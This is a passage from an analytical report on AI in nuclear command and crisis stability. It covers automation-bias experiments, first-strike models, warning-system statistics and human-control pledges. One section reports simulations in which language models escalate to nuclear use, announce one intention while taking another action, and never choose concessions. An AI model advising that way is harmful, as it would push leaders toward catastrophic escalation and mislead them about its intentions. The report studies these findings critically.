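| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This pattern fits the idea that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are more selective. Participants also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, but this made little difference to those with low general trust in AI.

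The evidence is weaker for experts than the table suggests. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The published coefficients also imply that the combined curve reaches 16% only at a perfect score of 1, while the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At that score, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for beginners. The curve peaks at about 0.42, yet three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31, so for most of them a stronger background went with more reliance on AI. (The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of about 0.22.)

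The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Judgement is better measured by whether people changed their answers at the right times. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of these decisions rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they rejected correct advice almost as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%.

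Military training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, though the study cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the other group's 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were still harder to mislead after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. Neither group was making decisions with lives at stake.

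In both groups, ignoring good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. This does not prove distrust of AI, since some people may have been confident in their first answer, but it suggests that automation bias is not the only danger. Kahn and colleagues recall that when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. A missile-warning officer could similarly reject software's correct identification of a false alarm.

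### Is there a race to put AI into nuclear command?

Some writers think a race has already begun. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American military studies centre, describes an ungoverned "tripolar arms race" between the United States, Russia and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that the history of the nuclear arms race would read much the same if AI replaced nuclear weapons in it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a race to build artificial general intelligence would leave governments less time to reduce nuclear risk.

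According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but that it could include one in military applications. The adoption of AI in nuclear command would be a race only if one state adopted it because another had done so or seemed likely to. Two states would not be racing if they replaced old equipment at the same time, each for its own reasons.

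There is strong evidence that American forces in general are adopting AI quickly. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war with Iran and used AI to help choose priorities and plan attacks, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, War on the Rocks reported. A presidential memorandum in June ordered even faster adoption, though it also required the systems to be reliable and controllable. War on the Rocks warned that a 30-day deadline for deploying new models left too little time to find their faults, and that operators would learn to bypass models they did not trust. On Horowitz's account, this would be a quick shift from overconfidence to distrust.

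This activity could extend into nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network relies on AI to make sense of incoming data, and that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But the strategy does not show that a rival's nuclear AI prompted the plan.

There is also good evidence of restraint. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear AI is taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon. A former US official similarly told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear weapons tend to ask why they should discuss AI when they already have delayed programmes and growing foreign arsenals to worry about. In 2016, while the B-21 nuclear bomber was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers said he wanted a crew on board because "I like the man in the loop". In *AI Can Play a Limited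 but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) favours using language models to study how wars escalate, but argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

Horowitz gives a general reason to expect such caution. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders do not like to limit their own options. But most of this evidence is American, and much of it concerns the decision to launch. A government can refuse to automate launch and still hurry to adopt AI decision support. Mennesson and Harjani think it unrealistic to expect the United States and China to agree on limits to AI in nuclear command while their relations are so poor.

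Current nuclear build-ups have several causes that do not depend on AI. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all trying to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, partly with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, also points to the lapse of arms control agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon alleges that China wants low-yield warheads to strike military targets and deter non-nuclear attacks. Mennesson and Harjani also cite domestic politics, writing that power in China has become more concentrated in Xi Jinping and that it is unclear how much influence remains with the nuclear scientists who once argued for restraint.

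Fear of AI may still have contributed to China's nuclear build-up. Chinese scholars say they worry about American tracking of mobile launchers, and silos do not depend on hiding, so China's new silo fields could be partly a response to better tracking. They could equally be a way to launch faster or to give an attacker more targets than it can hit. A Center for a New American Security report (CNAS, 2025) describes China's build-up and advances in military AI as happening at the same time, which does not show that one caused the other.

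The evidence best supports the conclusion that major powers are competing over military AI in general. A separate race in nuclear command is possible but unproven, though official language could help start one. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is "AI-First" and presents adoption as a race. A Chinese planner who assumes that it covers nuclear forces will think American restraint unlikely. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to tone down claims about AI wonder weapons because such claims could intensify nuclear competition with Russia and China.

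## How these beliefs affect decisions in a crisis

A government may have years to prepare for a rival's AI, but in a crisis it may have only minutes to act on its suspicions. Its leaders must judge how likely the rival is to attack, and how much worse it would be to absorb that attack than to strike first. Fear of the rival's AI can raise both estimates. It can also make a false alarm more convincing and lead them to believe they have no time to check it.

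### Striking first out of fear

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would cost state A 95 if A struck first (F) and 100 if state B did (S), while peace would cost A nothing. Let q be the chance that B will attack if A waits. Waiting costs A an average of qS, so striking first looks better when:

qS > F, which means q > F / S

A would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking. If F fell to 60, the threshold would fall to 60%. New targeting software could lower F if it let A destroy more of the missiles that B would use to retaliate. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) sets out a fuller model of the same kind, in which each superpower chooses whether to strike or wait.

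B may fear A's software even if B thinks A is peaceful. With it, A would strike at a lower level of suspicion, so B has to worry about how suspicious A is, and A has to worry about B's worry. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this compounding worry could turn a small chance of attack into a large one even if both sides were rational. He called it a "multiplier" effect, after the one in economics.

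For example, suppose each state sees a 5% chance that the other will attack for its own reasons. Each also assumes that the other might strike out of fear, with a probability equal to half that state's own estimate of the chance of being attacked. B's 5% fear then raises A's estimate to about 7.4%. B reasons the same way and also reaches 7.4%, which gives A a little more to fear. The estimates settle at:

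q = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%

If both states decide that AI has made a first strike more tempting and raise the fraction from 0.5 to 0.8, their estimates settle at about 21%, although neither state has become more hostile. Both estimates would stay at 5% if each state knew that the other would strike only if it was at least 60% sure of being attacked, because a 5% fear would then give neither a reason to strike.

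Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, applied similar reasoning to whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. For each side, it compared the cost of striking first (F) with the potential cost of waiting and being struck (S). RAND's index multiplies the two sides' F/S ratios, so a value of 1 means that neither gains by going first. If F/S is 0.95 for both states, the index is 0.90, and if it is 0.60 for both, the index is 0.36.

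The index may not show which side has the incentive to strike. It is 0.57 when A's ratio is 0.60 and B's is 0.95, and about the same when both ratios are 0.755. It also leaves out q, so it measures how much incentive the forces create to strike first, regardless of what the two governments suspect about each other.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They warned that cutting the number of weapons alone might make matters worse, because weapon types and basing mattered more. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, later concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally reduce stability. AI would be harder to include in such calculations, since an analyst would have to guess how much a rival's software reduces the losses it would suffer by striking first.

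### What the calculation leaves out

The simple model assumes that A loses nothing under peace, but in a crisis peace may mean accepting a conventional defeat or the loss of territory. If peace means a loss of 20 for A, the threshold becomes (F − 20) / (S − 20). With F at 60, that is 50% instead of 60%. A leader who is losing therefore needs less evidence of an attack before a first strike looks better.

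The model also leaves out every choice except striking and waiting. If A could end the crisis by making a concession and losing 30, that would be better than striking first and losing 60, even if A were certain that B would otherwise attack. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) studies games that are completely stable despite a first-strike advantage and identifies four general conditions that ensure this stability.

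Leaders in a crisis may not calculate at all. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, compared them with research on errors of judgement, and sorted the reasons leaders might have for striking first. Most of these reasons involved desperation and fatalism more than calculation. Davis listed three especially dangerous ideas: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to strike first, and that going second would be far worse than going first.

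Davis's work was exploratory, and nobody can test such stories against real first strikes. Still, the work suggests how a rival's AI could influence leaders who never estimate F or S. If they believe the rival's software has found all their launchers, they may conclude that waiting is hopeless. Davis also warned that a policy of prompt retaliation can create pressure to pre-empt, because commanders may doubt they could launch in time after a warning. They would doubt it more if they suspected that someone had corrupted the warning software.

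There are also reasons to expect restraint. Davis noted that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and tend to place enormous value on avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. But he thought these habits might not survive the stress of a nuclear crisis.

### How suspicion changes the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one. In peacetime, leaders might put the chance of an attack in any period at 1 in 10,000. They would then expect a million periods to produce 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. They would then expect 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 91% chance of being real.

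The equipment is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what leaders believed before the alarm. A rival's AI can change that belief. If B's analysts decide that A's new targeting software makes an attack ten times more likely, they might raise their peacetime estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the same alarm would then be about 50% likely to be real.

Better warning software reduces false alarms but also makes each alarm more believable. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real if the detection rate stays at 99%.

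| Chance of attack before the alarm | With 0.1% false alarms | With 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

The effect of this improvement depends on how sure a state must be before it launches. In the earlier example of launch on warning, a state with secure submarines would launch only if it was more than 95% sure that an attack was real. In a crisis, it would never launch on the older system's alarms, because they are only 91% likely to be real. It would launch on the newer system's alarms, about 99 of which would be false in a million periods. A more vulnerable state, with a threshold of 67%, would have launched on all 990 of the older system's false alarms, so the newer system would cut its mistaken launches by 90%. For the secure state, rules that require further evidence matter more as its software improves.

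A second sensor can provide that evidence. If an independent radar had the same error rates as the older system, a matching report in the crisis case would raise the chance of a real attack from 91% to more than 99.9%. If the radar detected nothing, as in the Petrov incident, the chance would fall to about 9%. Leaders who are willing to wait a few minutes can therefore find out whether an alarm looks almost certainly real or probably false.

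### Does AI give leaders more time?

AI warning systems could plausibly give leaders more time. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could spot unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so finding the fault quickly could give leaders longer to talk. For example, if AI cut the time staff need to assess a warning from eight minutes to three, leaders would gain five minutes.

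They may not keep those minutes, particularly if they treat the first assessment as final. Agahi points out that a program may detect a launch accurately but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Agahi warns against unchecked AI assessments by citing the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI greatly shortened targeting and a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. That case concerns conventional targeting, where commanders could usually have taken longer to check.

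AI can also slow a decision. In a 2024 Taiwan crisis game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders took longer to decide because they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. The delay might be useful if it exposed a mistake, but dangerous if it used up the time needed to call the other side. Whether AI speeds up or slows down a decision therefore depends on procedures and training as well as on the software's speed.

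If AI saves a government time in a crisis, a rival cannot see whether its leaders use that time to deliberate or to decide sooner. Suppose state B test-fires a missile during a crisis with state A and needs 12 minutes to explain the test to A's leaders. If B thinks A will take 15 minutes to decide how to respond, it has good reason to call. If B thinks AI has cut this to 10 minutes, it may decide that a call would come too late and disperse its launchers instead. A would see the launchers moving and might see the missile test as more threatening. All this could happen even if A's leaders still took the full 15 minutes.

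A's plans can change for the same reason. Its leaders may buy AI to gain five more minutes for discussion, then give them up because they think B's software lets B act sooner. Both governments could end up with less time even though each wanted more. Neither the claim that AI gives leaders more time nor the claim that it leaves them less has been tested in a real nuclear crisis, but the first depends on more conditions, because each side has to gain the extra minutes, keep them and believe that the other has done so too.

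A state with secure forces is under less pressure to act quickly, because it can retaliate later. The introduction to Schelling's 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that could survive an attack and would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed.

### Would leaders trust AI advice?

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explored this question in a tabletop exercise, described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The scenarios introduced AI in stages: the first decision to adopt it, a rival's attempt to match the players, data fusion, decision support, attacks on that decision support and finally AI targeting.

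Players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. They worried that an attacker might have corrupted the data, especially when one system combined several sources. They also wanted to know how the military had tested the software and how often it was wrong. Some thought officials had learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

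AI researchers distrusted the systems in the game because they doubted that the systems were technically realistic, while policy specialists tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. The two groups also meant different things by "explainability". Researchers meant technical methods for showing how a model reaches its results, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. In a real crisis, a leader might ask for an expert's explanation and get the output of a technical method instead.

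These findings concern how people would use their own side's AI, but the exercise also produced some direct evidence about how they view a rival's. Players worried that an opponent's systems might be more biased than their own, and that its government might skip testing in a rush to deploy them. They were suspicious of their own AI but feared that the other side would rely on AI that was even worse. If both governments reasoned this way, each could overestimate how much AI influenced the other's decisions.

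The exercise is more useful for identifying concerns than for measuring them. Wehsener and colleagues did not establish how large the gap in trust was, but recommended further study. They thought decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have behaved very differently. Unlike the 580-player wargame, the exercise did not compare randomly assigned groups, so it cannot show that a rival's AI made players more willing to strike.

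### Generative AI and crisis planning

Older warning software mainly reports what sensors have detected. Generative AI can also write detailed accounts of what an opponent might do next, and some scholars fear that leaders will mistake these accounts for forecasts. A planner who repeatedly sees simulations in which China answers an American naval movement with nuclear weapons may start to see that response as normal. A precise percentage or a vivid animation could make the simulations more persuasive without adding evidence.

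AI-generated scenarios have already entered policy debate. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate a baseline and three alternatives: an American nuclear expansion, American first use of nuclear weapons, and a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. Each run varied assumptions such as alliance unity and willingness to take risks. Such simulations can help analysts explore possibilities, but a suspicious Chinese reader could take the scenario of American first use as a sign that Washington was considering it.

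A state's software may also misread a rival's response to that state's own actions. Suppose state A disperses its bombers as a precaution, and state B responds by moving its launchers out of their bases. A's software uses a 90% probability that a state preparing to attack would move its launchers, and a 30% probability that a peaceful state would. It therefore raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to about 14%. If B responds in the same way to two more of A's precautions, and the software counts each response as independent evidence, the estimate reaches about 59%.

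But B was reacting to A. If a peaceful B would also have moved its launchers 90% of the time after seeing A's bombers disperse, the moves are not evidence of its intentions, and the estimate should still be 5%. If B's software makes the same mistake, each side's precautions will seem to confirm the other's fears. People can make this error without AI, as the KGB's search for signs of attack showed. Generative AI might make the error harder to notice by fitting it into a coherent story.

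AI could also encourage restraint. Staff could ask a model how the opponent is likely to see the actions of the staff's own side, or how to end the crisis without either side losing face. Davis proposed in 1989 that staff prepare information displays to counter predictable dangerous ideas as they arose, and an AI adviser might do this faster. However, models may have fewer examples of successful restraint to learn from, because historians write more about wars than about crises that ended quietly.

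The case against generative AI rests mostly on fictional scenarios and research into older kinds of automation. It identifies ways planning could go wrong but does not show how often trained officers would make these mistakes. Only the argument about reactions and counter-reactions directly concerns how rivals perceive each other, while the rest is about whether leaders would get good advice.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

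In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and both sides moved at the same time.

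Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the resulting action but was not told that it was an accident.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule escalated. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only about a quarter of them.

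In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of the time. The two types of game also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Even so, a government that tested an AI adviser only in open-ended exercises could badly misjudge the advice it would give when time was short.

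A rival could make the same misjudgement. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of an all-out attack, citing its record of not carrying out its threats. GPT-5.2's most extreme escalation came just afterwards. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a copy of an opponent's model might test it under the wrong conditions and conclude that it was harmless.

One scenario came close to Schelling's problem. The instructions warned that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In the simple model's terms, Payne set q high and F/S low before play began. Gemini chose an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, reasoning that the intelligence had significant gaps and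 that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. The same warning did not always lead to a first strike. The scenario cannot show how such a fear would arise, because the instructions supplied it.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a model could "win" by launching one when its opponent did not. Real leaders would have to expect retaliation and live with the consequences. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, though differences between models under the same rules are more informative.

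In a 2024 simulation study that Payne recounts, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced those systems and the three that Payne tested, so these results may not hold for current models.

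All these simulations tested how models behave, which is relevant to the quality of their advice, but not how a government would react to learning that its rival used such a model. Researchers could test this directly by giving human players the same crisis, telling only some of them that the opponent's leaders were taking advice from AI, and comparing how willing the two groups were to strike first.

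## Whether states can convince rivals that their nuclear AI is safe and defensive

A state that wants to reassure a rival about its nuclear AI has to address two fears: that the AI will cause an unintended launch, and that it will help people plan a deliberate first strike. Governments have mostly addressed the first by promising to keep humans in control. That promise does little to ease the second, because humans in control could still order a first strike.

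### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The table shows which stages of a nuclear decision the main texts cover.

| Text | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
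|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | By implication | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | No | By implication | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Humans bear "ultimate responsibility" | Yes, for "relevant" weapons systems |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
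| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Yes | By implication | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The 2022 paper contains the broadest promise that nuclear-armed states have made jointly. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include warning, assessment and the drafting of options, but the governments did not define which actions are critical or what a person has to do. Suppose a program examines 10,000 objects, discards 9,997 and shows the other three to an officer, who checks them carefully. The government could claim that a human controlled the warning, even if the program had discarded a real missile.

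Biden and Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This does not rule out using AI to filter warnings, assess the opponent and draft options. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting, but Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement.

Even "the decision" is open to interpretation. Vaddi imagined a future president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would strike their targets without further approval. McGuire, the former State Department official, thought only the first decision to use nuclear weapons clearly required a human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, sees some logic in fully autonomous attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces once all-out nuclear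 war has begun, but accepts that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement.

In the 2025 defence act, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. That clause covers carrying out the decision, but not the analysis that precedes it. The Trump administration's 2026 report covers both, with a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the President's decisions. It omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which the Biden administration used in 2022. A rival could read the omission as a narrower promise or as a minor edit.

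Russia's report to the 2026 conference ended its long silence on the subject. In an unofficial translation, it describes a system in which "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. This wording is loose enough that it might even cover Perimeter. In most accounts of Perimeter, people would still carry out the launch, although the top leaders might be dead and unable to oversee it. According to War on the Rocks, Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

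North Korea's revised constitution affirms that the country will launch a nuclear attack automatically if an enemy targets its leaders, according to Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group.

### Votes and talks since 2025

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025, calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any AI in them. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice, but "without prejudice to national security", which lets a government withhold almost anything. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

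*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. The eight opponents in the earlier committee vote included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

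Washington, London and Paris therefore voted against a demand close to their own 2022 promise. A suspicious rival could conclude that the promise was empty, but governments also oppose resolutions because they dislike outside scrutiny. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime". The vote is better evidence that these states do not want to answer to the UN than that they want to automate nuclear launch.

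Other forums have achieved little. A 2023 American draft declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear use, but the published version omitted that promise, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference ended without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

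The nuclear states still talk to each other. Officials from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states met in New York in October 2026, but none of their governments had described the discussions publicly when the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) appeared. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

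The dialogue could still matter because existing channels are weak. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

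### Cheap pledges and costly signals

A government whose leaders never intended to give up human control concedes little by pledging to keep it. Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines. McGuire recalled that when he suggested an American pledge in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange and asked why anyone would automate such a decision. He thought the pledge entered the 2022 policy review almost because officials had bigger things to worry about.

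The pledges still have some value. Legislators and officials can judge their own country's programmes against them, and diplomats can build on their wording. McGuire also noted that China rarely agrees to say anything about nuclear policy.

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find harder to perform than one without them. That difference matters more than how hard the act is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calming a rival is worth 5 to any government. If a peaceful government would lose 3 by giving up a targeting tool and a hostile one would lose 8, only the peaceful one will give it up. If both would lose 3, both will give it up and the rival will learn nothing. If both would lose 8, neither will give it up.

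In the earlier worked example, a rival began with a 20% suspicion that a system supported planning for a first strike, and a pledge lowered this only to about 18%. Now suppose the rival sees a step that 60% of benign states but only 10% of hostile ones would take:

P(hostile | step) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%

The other 40% of benign states would refuse, perhaps to protect secrets. In 1,000 cases, 320 benign states and 180 hostile ones would refuse, so a refusal raises the probability that a state is hostile from 20% to 36%. Even a peaceful government that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to keep such a step off the agenda.

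Legislation can make a promise harder to break, because repealing a law takes a public vote, while a president can drop a policy quietly. Guerra (2025) suggests passing a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, partly to build confidence with China. The bill would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch. However, Beijing would have to trust Congress to notice violations inside secret programmes. The bill would also do little to calm fears of a first strike planned by people.

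### Definitions, notifications and hotlines

The principle of human control has little practical effect until governments agree on what it requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the principle into operational safeguards. The possible measures differ in how much information they would give a rival and how many secrets they would expose.

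Of the ways to reassure a rival, agreeing on shared definitions would reveal the least about a state's systems. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop covers weapons whose operator must select and authorise specific targets, so it does not fit software that sorts warning data. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop thought AI was less dangerous when people had time to check its output than when it supported a rapid decision. Governments could classify their systems by that distinction. A rival would then know what a state had promised, but not whether it was keeping the promise. A state could also evade the shared definitions by calling a targeting tool "intelligence analysis".

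Russia would be hard to bring into such an agreement. In 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. This objection may be a way to avoid limits, but offering to negotiate the definitions would help show whether it is.

A rival would learn from notifications when a new system entered service and what its owner said it was for. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems. These reports could reveal when crews were still learning to use new software and were easier to deceive.

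Notifications work better for missiles than for AI because a state that detects a launch can check whether it matches a notification. The United States and Russia already notify each other of ballistic missile tests, as do Russia and China, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement between Washington and Beijing. If a government left a program out of an AI report, however, its rivals would probably never know. Kimball therefore also wants independent audits, but auditors would need access that no nuclear state has offered.

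A crisis hotline lets a government ask a rival to explain an alarming event before it acts on its own software's assessment. For example, if China launched a missile during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing could tell Washington that the launch was a test and say where the missile would land. Radar could confirm the course within minutes. But a caller may reveal what its own sensors have seen, and the other side can lie or not answer. Wehsener and colleagues propose more secure communications, among other measures. Generative AI makes secure communications more urgent because it can imitate a leader's voice.

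### Fail-safe reviews and bans on particular uses

A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent check of nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to extend these reviews to AI. Reviewers could trace which information reaches a president only through software and what would happen if an attacker corrupted that information. A government can do this alone, without negotiation, a treaty or verification, as APLN (2026), a network of Asia-Pacific specialists, points out.

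If the government published only the fact of the review and its scope, it would expose very few secrets, but rivals would learn little. They could not tell whether the reviewers were independent or whether anyone had acted on their findings. A review is also a weak sign of peaceful intent, because a state planning a first strike wants to avoid accidents too. If 80% of benign states and 70% of hostile ones would hold a review, a rival that saw a 20% chance of hostile intent would lower its estimate only to about 18% on learning of one. A review is still the most practical first step, because the main benefit of a good one, a lower chance of accidents, does not depend on what rivals believe.

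A ban on specific uses would go further. Kimball proposes keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems. A state could show inspectors that the systems are disconnected without revealing any code, though the inspectors would learn something about the network's layout. The state could also reconnect the systems after the inspectors left. Even if the systems stayed disconnected, an officer could telephone the software's conclusion to someone with launch authority. The ban would make an automated launch harder, but it would not stop people from trusting bad advice from the software.

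Kimball also wants to forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets or revising them during a war. Such a ban would be a stronger sign of peaceful intent, since a first strike against mobile launchers depends on updating their positions quickly. But if conventional forces kept similar software, nuclear planners could copy its results, and a rival would have little chance of detecting the copying.

The ban would also disadvantage peaceful states. Ford believes a president under attack chooses from a limited set of prepared plans, with only minutes to ask for changes. An AI tool might help the president spare certain targets or estimate how many civilians an option would kill. A government with no plans for a first strike could therefore refuse the ban.

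### Exchanges on testing and technical verification

Engineers from rival states could compare how they test warning software, for example how they simulate an attack or how often they repeat tests after an update. Each side would learn how seriously the other takes errors. Test results are much more sensitive, because a rival could use a list of a program's failures to deceive it. A state could avoid disclosing how it tests its current software by describing tests of an older version.

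An article in War on the Rocks proposes a shared numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. Each state could design its own safeguards, but proving that a system met the limit would be very hard. If a program completes n independent trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. The trials would also have to be simulated, so they would prove little if a real crisis differed from the simulations.

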